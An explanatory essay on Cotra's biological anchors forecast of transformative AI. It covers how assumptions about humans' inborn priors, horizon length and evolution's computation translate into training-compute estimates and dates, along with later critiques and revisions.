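# Built-in priors and AGI timeline forecasts: the evolution anchor, the genome anchor and the case for new ideas

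## How a claim about inborn knowledge becomes a date

Built-in priors are the knowledge, biases or learning machinery that a learner has before it gains any experience. Humans appear to have a great deal of this and AI systems rather little. OpenAI trained its 2020 language model, GPT-3, on 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, equated this to about 3,000 years of human reading, and judged GPT-3 much less useful than a person for virtually every language-based job. Similarly, professional StarCraft players train for a few years, whereas DeepMind's AlphaStar program trained on 400,000 years' worth of play. AI systems lack what researchers call sample efficiency, the ability to learn a skill from little experience. One explanation for the human advantage is that natural selection produced good learners over hundreds of millions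 of years, and every child inherits the result.

That explanation bears on forecasts of advanced AI. Many forecasters try to predict when artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work at human level, will arrive. Ajeya Cotra, then an analyst at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, instead forecast transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI with at least as profound an impact as the Industrial Revolution. In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, an interview with Filan (2021), she made this concrete as economic growth ten times faster than today's, so that the economy doubles every two and a half years instead of every 25. If TAI needs something like the human inheritance, its developers must get that inheritance from somewhere, and how hard that is affects when TAI arrives.

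### Three kinds of prior

The simplest kind of prior is specific knowledge. Cotra suggests that babies may start out with some grasp of what faces look like, how human languages work, how physical things behave, and where one object ends and another begins. A second kind is the learner's architecture, meaning how the brain's parts connect and how the brain develops through infancy and childhood. The third is the learning algorithm and the drives that steer it. In a brain, this covers the rules by which synapses (the connections between neurons) strengthen or weaken, as well as motivation and attention, which determine what the learner spends its time on.

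Filan compared the forecast to the old dispute in psychology between nativists, who think much of the mind is inborn, and defenders of the blank slate. Cotra thought the two debates were related but not the same. Evolution may have hard-coded an excellent way of learning from small amounts of data but very little knowledge, with no inborn fear of tigers, for example. A child born this way would look like a blank slate to anyone listing its beliefs, but an engineer trying to build that child would still face the full problem of finding the learning algorithm.

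Cotra avoided the psychological literature, which she expected to be "a huge mess". The forecast's treatment of inborn knowledge is therefore based on the record of machine learning and rough evolutionary reasoning, not on experiments with infants.

### The two steps, and the lifetime anchor

Forecasters had compared computers with brains for decades. As *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) recounts, the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted in 1988 that AGI would come in 2010, then in 1999 moved the date to 2040. Around 2000, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg each predicted the late 2020s. All three based their dates on the number of operations a brain performs each second. Cotra objected that a computer fast enough to run a brain is little use without the program, and that these forecasts left out the computation needed to find it.

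Cotra's draft report of July 2020 reaches a date in two steps. The first estimates how much computation it would take to train a transformative model with 2020 methods, measured in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. The second estimates when some project could afford that much. According to a guide to the report by the research group Epoch AI, the second step assumes that algorithms become twice as efficient every two to three years, the price of computation halves about every two and a half years, and spending on a single training run grows until it reaches 1% of the largest economy's GDP. At those rates, efficiency and price together make a given result ten times cheaper in about four years. Each tenfold increase in the computation required therefore delays the date by about four years, or less while spending is still growing. When Cotra circulated the draft in *Draft report on AI timelines*,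 she warned that the specific estimates were "very much in flux".

To get a number for the first step, Cotra used biological anchors, quantities from biology that might indicate how much computation the training would need. The lifetime anchor is the easiest to work through. Her central estimate for the brain's speed is 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, on the reasoning that it has somewhere between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ synapses, that each fires about once a second, and that each firing is worth between one and ten operations. A person takes about a billion seconds, or 32 years, to grow from infancy to peak productivity. Multiplying the two gives:

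10¹⁵ FLOP per second × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁴ FLOP

This is only about ten times what DeepMind used to train AlphaStar. Cotra did not believe TAI could be so cheap. Even on the assumption that a human lifetime is the right comparison, she raised the figure about a thousandfold, to 10²⁷, and gave four reasons:

- AI models already consume far more experience than a person does: about 100 lifetimes for GPT-3 and 10,000 for AlphaStar.
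- Cotra expected a transformative model to run on about ten times the brain's computation. A larger model also needs more training data, so a tenfold increase in size raises the training bill about a hundredfold.
- Human technology compares worse with nature in the cost of making a thing than in the cost of running it. Cotra likened a lifetime's learning to the cost of manufacture, where human products tend to be 1,000 to 100,000 times worse.
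- Babies may have "baked-in priors" from evolution. Even if researchers could give a model the same priors fairly easily, they might need some trial and error to do it, or the model might need extra training at the start to catch up.

The thousandfold adjustment is a judgement, which Cotra called somewhat arbitrary. She then ruled out anything below 10²³ FLOP, because some company would surely have built TAI by 2020 if that had been enough, and partly discounted everything from there up to 10²⁷. This raised the lifetime anchor's median to 10²⁸ FLOP.

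Inborn knowledge adds only a modest amount to this calculation, because the lifetime anchor assumes that researchers can more or less write down the algorithm by which a baby develops. If they cannot, and have to repeat the search that produced it, the evolution anchor applies. It counts the computation in every animal nervous system since the first neurons, which comes to about 10⁴¹ FLOP. The two raw figures differ by 17 factors of ten, although both describe what it took to make the same adult human. At four years per factor of ten, that difference corresponds to about 70 years. Growing budgets would shorten that, and the limits Cotra set on future progress in hardware and algorithms would lengthen it.

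### The training formula

Cotra thought both of these anchors unlikely to be the right guide. Most of her weight went to hypotheses that ask what it would cost to train a model of roughly brain size with ordinary machine learning. For these she used a formula:

Training FLOP = F × H × K·P^α

F is the computation the model performs per subjective second, which is the time it takes the model to process as much data as a human does in one second. For a language model, a subjective second is three or four words of text, however fast the hardware runs. Cotra centred F on 10¹⁶ FLOP, ten times her figure for the brain. She set it higher because she thought engineers' designs tend to be less efficient than evolved ones, though she also thought a transformative model need not do everything a brain does, which offsets part of the difference.

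P is the number of parameters, the numbers in a model that training adjusts. Cotra assumed the same ratio of computation to parameters as in existing networks and got about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, slightly fewer than the synapses in a human brain. K and α are constants that convert the parameter count into a number of data points. She took them from theory and measurements of existing models. With α near 0.8, a model with twice the parameters needs about 1.7 times the data.

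H, the effective horizon length, is the amount of experience, in subjective seconds, that it takes to tell whether a change to the model helped. It fixes how long one data point lasts. A language model that guesses the next word finds out at once whether it was right. A StarCraft program may have to play for ten minutes before it learns whether it won, and a student may work for an hour on a mathematics problem before turning to the answer at the back of the book. For an animal under natural selection, one data point is a life, at the end of which it has reproduced or it has not. (Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, has its own "horizon length": how far ahead the algorithm takes rewards into account. *The effect of horizon length on scaling laws* separates the two, and treats Cotra's quantity as a multiplier on the number of samples.)

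Cotra thought H could plausibly be anywhere from one subjective second to several subjective years, and named it her biggest source of uncertainty. With F and P at their central values and K at 1,700, the value in one of her examples, a horizon of one year gives about 2 × 10³⁸ FLOP, and a horizon of half a minute gives about a millionth of that.

### Why the horizon might be years long

The case for a long horizon starts from the premise that to speed up growth tenfold, TAI would have to take over a wide range of jobs or advance scientific research very quickly. Either way, it would keep encountering things that were not in its training data, and Cotra concluded that it would need to learn new skills about as efficiently as a person.

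Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard training method, is nowhere near that efficient. It makes the same kind of small correction to the parameters after every batch of data, whereas a person can reason about what a particular surprise implies. Researchers had used SGD for decades without a dramatic gain in its sample efficiency, so Cotra doubted that anyone would soon write a human-level learning algorithm by hand. She expected meta-learning instead, in which developers use a slow, crude method such as SGD to train a system until it can learn new things quickly by its own internal process.

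Cotra's best guess was that natural selection had tuned brain architecture, motivation, attention and synaptic change over hundreds of millions of generations, partly for the ability to learn. Those generations typically lasted months or years. Finding out which of two similar animals learns better requires watching both learn for a long time, and the same may be true of two versions of a model. She therefore took a horizon of months or years as the "naive" default. She used generation times only to set this horizon, H, and still took the number of data points from the behaviour of existing neural networks, so her estimate does not assume that training must repeat all of evolution's computation.

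Meta-learning had achieved little by 2020, which Cotra explained by its cost. A model with 3 billion parameters and 10¹¹ FLOP per subjective second is between a bee's brain and a mouse's in size. Under the formula, training it to master unfamiliar video games as fast as people do, at one hour per data point, would take about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or $200 million at her optimistic 2020 price. Nobody had spent that much on a skill with so little commercial value. Her explanation is consistent with the facts, but it also meant that the theory had not yet been properly tested.

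Several things could shorten the horizon. Human trainers can reward behaviour that they expect to be useful later, much as parents praise a child for brushing its teeth. Long tasks may also break into short ones. Karnofsky points out in *Forecasting transformative AI* that a model trained only to write a good next sentence could write a whole essay one sentence at a time. OpenAI's program for the game Dota 2 played strongly with a horizon of about two minutes, although a match lasts around 20 minutes.

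How much such shortcuts help depends on how much of the training must be on long-horizon skills. In one of Cotra's illustrations, a fixed share of the data goes to the skills with the shortest horizons, the same share of what remains goes to skills with horizons ten times longer, and so on up to 32 years. The overall horizon is 15 minutes if that share is 80% and 4.4 years if it is 20%. Nobody had measured the share, and Cotra found that differing intuitions about the mix of horizons drove much of the disagreement over timelines among the people she spoke to.

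### Six hypotheses and their weights

Cotra split the possible horizons into three bands, which together with the lifetime, genome and evolution anchors make six hypotheses. The genome anchor combines the long horizon with the assumption that the model needs only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes.

| Hypothesis | Basis of the estimate | Median training FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
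| Lifetime | One brain from birth to age 32, raised about a thousandfold | 10²⁷ (10²⁸ after the final adjustment) | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain-sized network; 1 second to 17 minutes per data point | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | Parameters equal to bytes in the genome; 1 to 32 years per data point | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Brain-sized network; 17 minutes to 1.7 weeks per data point | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
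| Long horizon | Brain-sized network; 1.7 weeks to 32 years per data point | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | All animal nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | More than the evolution hypothesis predicts | no estimate | 10% |

The medians come from full probability distributions, so they do not match the formula's central values exactly. Epoch AI's guide swaps two of the weights, listing 15% for the short horizon and 20% for the long one.

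The three kinds of prior change these figures by very different amounts. Specific knowledge accounts for some part of the lifetime anchor's thousandfold factor, and architecture for much of the tenfold allowance in F. The learning algorithm might stretch the horizon from seconds to years, and the medians for the short and long horizons differ by a factor of ten million. Accepting that babies are born knowing a lot about faces and objects would therefore barely change a forecaster's date, while believing that efficient learning has to come from years-long trials would change it a great deal.

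Cotra set the weights by judgement, starting with the hypothesis requiring the most computation. She gave a 90% chance that evolution's computation or less would be enough, and an 80% chance that the long-horizon estimate or less would be. She rated the medium horizon the most likely single hypothesis because she expected the available shortcuts to shorten a horizon of months by two or three orders of magnitude, and thought five or six less probable. The combined forecast has a median of around 2050. Cotra told Filan that weighting all the anchors equally would have left the median much the same but considerably changed the odds for the next five or ten years. Most of the criticism she had received by then was about the weights. Some critics thought the lifetime anchor would work, while others thought that any less computation than evolution's probably would not be enough.

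## What evolution's search would cost: the evolution and genome anchors

Both anchors assume that natural selection gave humans some crucial mental ability, such as learning from little experience, and that developers will have to run their own search to get it into a model. Under the evolution anchor, that search takes as much computation as natural selection used, while the genome anchor puts the amount far lower because what the search must find is only as large as a genome.

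### Counting every nervous system

Cotra multiplied the time since the first neurons by the total rate of computation in animals' nervous systems at a typical moment. Nearly all animals have neurons, so she dated the first neurons to the split between animals and other complex-celled life, about 600 million years (roughly 10¹⁶ seconds) ago.

For the second factor she turned to nematodes, a group of tiny worms with somewhere between 10²⁰ and 10²² members alive today. The best-studied species has about 7,500 synapses, and Cotra credited each worm with 10⁴ FLOP per second. With 10²¹ worms, that makes 10²⁵ FLOP per second. Seven billion humans at 10¹⁵ each add up to 7 × 10²⁴, which is nearly as much, but for most of evolutionary history there were few humans or none, whereas very small animals have probably always been about as numerous as they are now. She therefore let the nematode stand in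 for the "average ancestor". Modern nematodes are not human ancestors, but they are a reasonable proxy for the small-brained animals that natural selection mostly had to work with. The total is:

10¹⁶ seconds × 10²¹ animals × 10⁴ FLOP per second each = 10⁴¹ FLOP

The inputs to the evolution anchor are rough. The nematode population alone is uncertain by a factor of 100, and Cotra had spent less time on this hypothesis than on any of the others.

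Using a count of past computation to estimate future training compute requires the premise that researchers' architectures and training algorithms are about as efficient as natural selection. The baseline is a simulation that applies selection, starting from a randomly connected network of a few dozen neurons. The anchor doesn't specify the size of the final model. Developers might use 10⁴¹ FLOP to train a model a hundred times larger than Cotra's central guess, a smaller one with far more data, or one that grows during training as brains did over evolution.

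Cotra thought the premise too pessimistic. Animal populations depend on how many animals their niche can support, so they were probably far larger than a search for intelligence needed. Survival is also a noisy test, since a quick learner can still starve or be eaten, whereas developers could test for learning directly. She also noted that AlphaStar's whole training run used about 10²³ FLOP, which on her figures is a small fraction of one second of evolution. If the two processes were equally efficient, AlphaStar should have been no more capable than the first jellyfish-like animals. Ahuja and Schmidt (2023), in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, made the same comparison with OpenAI's GPT-4, whose estimated 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP equals about two seconds of evolution.

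These comparisons show that training beats natural selection at particular skills such as playing games or recognising objects. They are weaker evidence about fast learning, the ability whose compute requirements the anchor was meant to estimate. In *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, Quintin Pope argues more generally that the best known way to use a fixed amount of compute is to train one large model rather than millions of much smaller ones with slightly different designs, and that evolution's method was closer to the second.

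Cotra nevertheless left the median at 10⁴¹. She might have undercounted, for example by ignoring the forerunners of neurons, or the computation needed to simulate early animals' DNA, which could exceed that needed for their few nerve cells. Cutting the estimate by several orders of magnitude would also have put the evolution anchor below the long-horizon hypothesis, at 10³⁸, which would be odd because the anchor is supposed to describe a search less efficient than SGD. She therefore deliberately erred on the high side.

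### What critics would add or take away

Ahuja and Schmidt collected the published criticisms and noticed that they mix up how much computation evolution used with how much people would need to produce intelligence by a similar method. Many of the largest disagreements come from this confusion.

Jennifer Lin and Nuño Sempere objected that neurons respond to their surroundings, so anyone rerunning evolution would have to simulate a world too. Lin added that each brain would need a simulated body to connect it to that world. She gave no figure but thought this could take a significant share of the total computation. Sempere suggested two comparisons, the video game Minecraft, which needs hardware capable of about 5 × 10¹¹ FLOP per second, and a simulation of the Earth's atmosphere, at about 4 × 10¹³. Ahuja and Schmidt calculated that these would add between 5 × 10²⁷ and 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP over the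 whole of evolution, less than a hundred-billionth of 10⁴¹.

Those estimates assume that all the animals share one modest simulated world. A more detailed world would still be manageable. Doubling the total compute would provide 10²⁵ FLOP per second for the environment, or about 2 × 10¹⁰ for every square metre of the planet's surface. The objection becomes serious only if each animal needs its own detailed environment. Running a separate copy of Minecraft for every nematode would take 50 million times as much compute as running the worm's neurons, and would raise the total to 5 × 10⁴⁸ FLOP.

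A blogger who writes as Meandering Moose went further and estimated the compute needed to simulate evolution atom by atom. The estimate assumes ten billion people with 10²⁸ atoms each, multiplies by a million to cover other life and the environment, and allows one FLOP per atom per second, which comes to 10⁶⁰ FLOP over evolutionary time. Ahuja and Schmidt thought one FLOP per atom was much too low and the factor of a million arbitrary. In any case, this is the compute needed to copy the Earth, and nobody has argued that developers would need to do that.

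Ege Erdil approached the problem through energy. The Earth takes in about 4 × 10²⁴ joules a year from the Sun. Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, equal to kT ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T the temperature. At 3 kelvin, roughly the temperature of deep space, the Earth's budget would pay for about 10⁴⁷ erasures a year. Erdil then made four deductions:

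- One FLOP probably takes 100 to 1,000 erasures (two to three orders of magnitude).
- Real physical systems operate far above the minimum energy (four to five).
- Most of the energy plays no part in evolution (two to three).
- The Earth's surface is at about 300 kelvin, not 3 (two).

Taking off 11 orders of magnitude leaves 10³⁶ FLOP a year, or 10⁴⁵ over a billion years. This is 10,000 times Cotra's figure, but the two are compatible because Erdil's number is closer to a ceiling on all the computation life could have done. It is a reason to raise the anchor only if you think important computation happened outside nervous systems. Ahuja and Schmidt add that simulating a process can take more energy than the process itself, so the ceiling may not hold for a simulation.

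Ahuja and Schmidt also tried to tighten the upper bound by replacing Landauer's limit with the efficiency of the human brain, or of the whole human body, assuming that the average joule of sunlight does less computing than a joule in a person. This gave upper bounds of about 6 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP from the brain and 2 × 10⁴⁰ from the body. The change in efficiency cannot explain the whole reduction. A brain performing 10¹⁵ FLOP per second on 20 watts, multiplied by a billion years of Erdil's energy budget, gives about 2 × 10⁴⁷ FLOP. The rest of the reduction must come from other deductions in their spreadsheet, and they warned that the conversion from energy to FLOP "might be fundamentally flawed". Taken at face value, the revised bounds barely matter, because they are within a factor of about five of Cotra's 10⁴¹. Their best guesses, 2 × 10³⁷ and 9 × 10³⁷ FLOP, would matter more, because both are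 more than a thousand times lower than Cotra's figure.

The most serious argument for a higher figure is that evolution may have been lucky to produce intelligence on Earth. People can only find themselves on a planet where intelligence evolved, so its appearance here is weak evidence that evolution usually produces it. Evolving it may have required several "hard steps", each unlikely to happen in the time available. Erdil used a model by the economist Robin Hanson in which there are about six hard steps (plausibly three to 12) and one expansionist civilisation arises per 10²⁰ planets.

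One long run achieves far more than many short ones of the same total length, so multiplying the compute by 10²⁰ would give too high an estimate. The chance of passing n hard steps in time is roughly proportional to the nth power of the time available. To match 10²⁰ separate planets, a single run would have to be about 2,000 times longer if there are six steps, or about five million times longer if there are three. Erdil put the correction at up to six orders of magnitude, which would raise the anchor to as much as 10⁴⁷.

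The correction could also be zero. If hard steps are evenly spaced, the last one happened around 300 million years ago. Erdil argued that the abilities specific to general intelligence appeared much later, within the last 10 million years. On that view, the unlikely events came earlier, and intelligence followed without much further luck. This argument depends on whether animals 300 million years ago already had the hard-to-find parts of the learning algorithm.

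Lin also favored a higher estimate because natural selection searched a much larger set of designs than the neural networks of 2020 cover, including brains with elaborate feedback connections and brains that rewire themselves during life. Nobody has worked out how large that set is, so the objection remains unquantified. By contrast, Marius Hobbhahn cut the anchor's weight from 10% to 3% because he considered evolutionary algorithms very inefficient.

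### A search the size of a genome

Evolution searched through genomes rather than directly through all possible brains. Each genome was small but directed the growth of a large brain. The human genome has about three billion base pairs. Each base pair can take one of four values, so it holds two bits, and the whole genome holds about 750 megabytes.

For the genome anchor, Cotra supposed that a transformative model performs about as much computation as a brain, 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second with her usual allowance, but has only 7.5 × 10⁸ parameters, one for each byte of the genome. Matching parameters to bytes was a simplification, and she noted that a more careful version would account for what fraction of the genome concerns the brain and how well human designs compare with it. She set the horizon between one and 32 subjective years, typically about five, and used the same training formula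 as for ordinary networks. The median was about 3 × 10³³ FLOP, or two to three data points per parameter, each lasting years.

The genome anchor requires less training compute than a brain-sized network with a long horizon because it has about 400,000 times fewer parameters. There are two ways to understand how developers might achieve this reduction in compute.

On the first reading, researchers with 2020 methods could design a genome-like architecture within two to five years. Cotra was very sceptical of this. Each parameter would have to take part in millions of operations every time the network runs, compared with between one and 100 in an ordinary network. Such a design is much closer to a conventional program, and writing it would require detailed knowledge of what the program should do. If compact designs of this kind were easy to find, researchers would already have been using them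 to save money. Researchers would have to learn how the genome builds a brain, or invent something equally good without that knowledge. Even then, SGD might be unable to search the resulting space efficiently, and the data requirement would then grow faster than the formula predicts.

The second reading assumes an ordinary neural network and uses the genome to estimate how much of the training must involve long tasks. The model might have hundreds of trillions of parameters and learn nearly everything from short tasks. Only a small core, about as much as a genome can specify, would need data points lasting years. Cotra found this reading more plausible, and it was her main reason for giving the anchor any weight, though she saw no strong reason to prefer it to other ways of estimating the mix of short and long horizons.

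Her evidence against both readings came from mice, whose genome is essentially the same size as a human's. In her video-game example, an ordinary network cost about $200 million to train. If the number of bytes in the genome determined the amount of data instead, the cost would be:

10¹¹ FLOP per subjective second × 3,600 seconds × 7.5 × 10⁸ data points = 2.7 × 10²³ FLOP

At 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar that is $2.7 million, although Cotra's report gives $2.25 million. Many laboratories could have afforded either sum in 2020. Several had tried and failed to build systems that learn complex skills quickly, and Cotra took this as substantial evidence against the anchor.

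This counts more heavily against the second reading, which implies that an ordinary network and a modest amount of slow training should have been enough. On the first reading, the missing piece is an architecture that nobody had yet designed, and training that used little compute would not have supplied it. The argument also assumes that the laboratories knew how to set up the right training problem and failed anyway.

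Later work on scaling affects the genome anchor less than the others. In 2022 Jacob Hilton, commenting on nostalgebraist's post about *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, noted that newer measurements pointed to data growing in direct proportion to parameters, whereas Cotra had estimated that it grows with their 0.8 power. For a model 100,000 times larger than those of the day, this change means ten times as much training computation. A genome-sized parameter count was already within the range of existing models, so it involves no such extrapolation. The horizon length is a bigger weakness. *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis*, by a researcher at Epoch AI, tentatively concludes that horizon lengths cannot in practice predict the computation needed to train transformative AI, because they are hard to measure and because techniques such as moving from easy tasks to difficult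 ones can reduce the computation by an unknown amount.

### Writing the learning algorithm by hand

The genome anchor still requires a long automated search, though one that uses less computation than the evolution anchor's. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021), Steven Byrnes argued that such a search may be unnecessary. He compared the genome to the source code that engineers write for a learning program, a person's lifetime of learning to training the program, and an adult's thinking to the trained model. Engineers take the place of evolution in this comparison, so most of the computation still needed is for the learning within one lifetime, which brings the estimate back towards the lifetime anchor.

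Byrnes objected to the idea that an automated search would do most of the design and produce a learning algorithm that nobody understood. He had no objection to automated search as such, and expected developers to use it to adjust settings in algorithms they had designed. One of his arguments was that people had written every well-known learning algorithm, just as the people who built flapping machines had studied birds and aerodynamics rather than breeding machines over many generations.

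There was also a reason to expect this to continue. Automated search works well for programs that take little compute to run but are very complicated, such as one that recognises trucks in photographs. Learning algorithms take a lot of compute to run, but Byrnes thought they depended on a few general principles, for instance that things seen before are likely to appear again. If each trial of a new learner takes weeks or months, a search can gather only a few dozen bits of information in a reasonable time, which is enough to tune a design but far too little to invent one. The programmers would instead look at each result, form a theory about what went wrong and change the code.

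The size of the genome supports part of this picture. The genome holds less than a gigabyte, while the neocortex has more than 100 trillion synapses, so Byrnes concluded that people learn almost all their knowledge during their lives. A reader pointed out that the number of synapses doesn't measure stored information. Byrnes accepted the correction but thought his conclusion would still hold. If it does, specific knowledge is a small part of what people inherit, and developers have to reproduce the learning algorithm. That algorithm may still be too complicated for people to write, since the genome's 750 megabytes leave room for a very complicated program.

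Several commenters disputed the claim that people always write the learning algorithm. One cited a 2021 paper by Co-Reyes and colleagues in which an automated search found temporal-difference learning, a standard method in reinforcement learning. Byrnes replied that the search had chosen only one formula, at most 104 bits of information, within probably thousands of lines of human-written code, and that the researchers had made sure the options included the known method. Another commenter said that machine learning differs from aircraft design because it already relies on enormous automated searches, and that trained models had improved greatly while the algorithms that trained them had changed little. Byrnes conceded some of this but pointed to human inventions such as the transformer, the network design behind GPT-3.

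GPT-3 was the most awkward case because it could perform an unfamiliar task after reading a few examples, although nobody had programmed that ability. Some commenters considered this a learning algorithm that SGD had found. Byrnes thought it too limited to count because the model's parameters stay fixed while it reads. A person learning linear algebra, he argued, has to build many new ideas on top of one another, which requires lasting changes in the brain. A commenter answered that a model could keep such knowledge in an external memory. They eventually agreed that one of the main questions behind their disagreement was whether a reasonably efficient AGI could work without editing its own parameters after training.

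One respondent accepted that progress in meta-learning had been weak, and took this as a modest reason to think that a fully automated approach would take "more like 10^33 operations" than 10²⁸. The higher figure is close to the genome anchor's median and eight orders of magnitude below the evolution anchor. Byrnes expected sample efficiency to improve, because many researchers were working on it and some efficient methods already existed but had not been scaled up. A commenter asked why that should happen soon, after years of slow progress. Without better sample efficiency, the commenter estimated that a brain-sized model that could not rely on short-horizon training would need 10³⁰ FLOP or more, which might be within reach in 20 years but probably not in ten.

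## How far the anchors move the date, and how the forecast has fared

### From FLOP to years

To turn a training requirement into a date, Cotra compared it with the largest training run that any project could afford in each year from 2025 to 2100. Three trends raise that amount, and Cotra gave each of them a ceiling:

- The most expensive training run costs $1 billion in 2025, and its cost doubles every two years until it reaches 1% of the largest economy's GDP. After that it grows only as fast as the economy, at 3% a year. At these rates, spending reaches the ceiling in the early 2040s.
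- A dollar buys 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2025 and twice as much every two and a half years, levelling off at 10²⁴, about six orders of magnitude higher.
- Algorithmic progress, which halves the computation required every two to three years, has a ceiling that differs from one anchor to another, as Epoch AI explains in its guide.

The ceilings matter most for the evolution anchor. With spending and hardware both at their limits, a project in 2100 could afford about 2 × 10³⁶ FLOP. Reaching the anchor's 10⁴¹ FLOP would still require algorithms some 50,000 times more efficient than those of 2020.

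Combining these trends with the weighted anchors gave about an 8% chance that the training computation for TAI would become affordable before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The median was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision. A project that could afford the computation would still need time to build the model.

### What a disagreement about priors is worth in years

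Forecasters often combine the three trends into effective compute, which is physical computation multiplied by the gains from algorithmic progress. Under Cotra's assumptions, spending grows 1.41-fold a year, FLOP per dollar 1.32-fold and algorithmic efficiency about 1.3-fold, so effective compute grows about 2.4-fold. Data from the years since suggest 10.7-fold. The time needed to reach an anchor is then:

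Years = orders of magnitude still to go ÷ log₁₀(yearly growth)

GPT-3's training run, the largest of 2020, used about 10²³ FLOP. The genome anchor is about 10.5 orders of magnitude higher, and the evolution anchor about 18.

| Anchor | Central estimate of training FLOP | Years from 2020 at 2.4-fold growth | Years from 2020 at 10.7-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime (adjusted) | 10²⁸ | 13 | 5 |
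| Short horizon | 10³² | 24 | 9 |
| Genome | 3 × 10³³ | 28 | 10 |
| Medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30 | 11 |
| Long horizon | 10³⁷ | 37 | 14 |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 47 | 17 |

The figures for the short and long horizons are the approximate centres in Epoch AI's guide, and each differs by a factor of ten from the median listed with the six hypotheses. The years come from simple extrapolation, which ignores the ceilings and the burst of spending that Cotra expected between 2020 and 2025. Including that burst would make the dates in the slower column about six years earlier. The gaps between the anchors are more informative than the dates. Switching from the genome anchor to the evolution anchor makes the date about 20 years later at 2.4-fold growth and about seven years later at 10.7-fold growth.

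### Cotra's revisions

In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) moved her median date for TAI from 2050 to about 2040. She put the chance of TAI at 15% by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. She gave three main reasons for the earlier date: a lower bar for what would count as transformative, a better chance that short-horizon training would be enough, and surprisingly fast progress in the field. Possible regulation and the size of the investment required were reasons for a later date.

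The reason about short horizons bears most directly on built-in priors. If a model can learn what it needs from tasks with quick feedback, its developers don't have to repeat the long trials by which natural selection presumably shaped human learning. By Epoch AI's figures, training would take about five orders of magnitude less compute under the short-horizon hypothesis than under the long-horizon one.

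In a later online comment, Cotra said she expected a milestone substantially weaker than TAI to arrive a year or two later than another forecaster did. This implied about a 25% chance by 2028 and a 50% chance by 2031 or 2032, around five times the probabilities the 2020 model gave for those years. Part of the difference comes from the weaker milestone.

### Where the growth rates went wrong

In 2025 John Crox compared the growth assumptions behind these forecasts with newer data from Epoch AI. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Scott Alexander, 2026) uses that comparison to explain why a date in the 2050s no longer looked plausible. Epoch found that the physical computation used in training had grown 3.6-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency 3-fold, which multiply to the 10.7-fold annual total, allowing for rounding. Alexander puts Cotra's expected total at 3.6-fold a year, but her assumptions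 multiply to about 2.4-fold.

Cotra's forecast of physical computation was good, though a few times too high. A billion dollars at her 2025 price would buy 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released early that year, used more than 10²⁶ at an estimated cost of $400 million. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* compares her figures with those of superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records, who took part in a 2022 tournament on existential risk. Their median forecast for the most expensive training run of 2024 was $35 million, which was too low by roughly a factor of ten.

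The forecast's main error was its estimate of algorithmic progress. Cotra had spent less time on this than on any other major component, and relied mostly on a 2020 study by Hernandez and Brown. They retrained image-recognition networks from successive years and measured how much computation each needed to match AlexNet, a network from 2012. The amount fell 44-fold in seven years, halving about every 16 months. Cotra assumed a slower halving time of two or three years because researchers can optimise directly for a narrow benchmark, whereas TAI might require separate advances in vision, language and motor control.

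That adjustment explains only part of the shortfall, because halving every 16 months equals a 1.7-fold yearly gain, still well below 3-fold. Alexander attributes the rest to the choice of image recognition, which was comparatively easy and had less room left for improvement than the tasks at the frontier of AI. Changing only Cotra's 1.3 to 3 raises the growth of effective compute to 5.6-fold a year. The genome anchor is then reached 14 years after 2020 instead of 28, so this one correction accounts for most of the difference between the two columns of the table.

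Crox also updated Tom Davidson's 2023 successor to Cotra's model. As *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* explains, Davidson kept Cotra's method of estimating the training requirement but added the effect of AI systems speeding up AI research. His model originally predicted that around 2040, AI would be able to do every task people did for pay in 2020, at competitive cost and after at most a year of adaptation. Crox's update moved that date to about 2030.

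Epoch's numbers account for only part of the change in date, though Alexander presents the new date as the result of putting them into the model. On their own, they moved the date to late 2034. Crox also cut the training requirement from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² FLOP, measured against 2022 algorithms. Crox based this cut on a judgement that the best models of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks, and on Davidson's estimate that going from 1% to 100% takes about a millionfold increase in effective compute. Together, the two changes gave late 2028, and Crox settled on 2030 as an average after considering faster and slower scenarios.

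Crox based the reduced requirement on an extrapolation from what existing models could do, not on nematodes or genomes, and acknowledged that this change was more debatable than the update to growth rates. The date moved to about 2035 in the conservative scenario, where models could automate only 1% of research tasks, the remaining distance was a hundred times greater and growth slowed sharply.

### How secure the new growth rate is

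The 3-fold figure has some independent support. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, from February 2026, collects estimates by Epoch AI, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, and Gundlach and colleagues, all between about 3-fold and 4-fold a year. An Epoch AI newsletter gives a best guess of 10-fold a year once all training is included, with a much wider 80% interval of 2-fold to 50-fold. Few models have both published training computation and scores on a test that stays useful for years, and some of the statistical methods assume that all laboratories have equally good algorithms at any given time.

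It is also unclear what the estimates measure. Much of the gain may come from better training data, including text generated by other models, and some may come from a few inventions whose benefit grows with scale. In one experiment that Epoch AI describes, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older network design, the LSTM, at 10¹⁵ FLOP, and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. Developers get the larger saving only by paying for larger training runs. If this effect is common, algorithmic progress would slow when spending does, and forecasters who treat the two as independent will be too optimistic about growth after a fall in investment.

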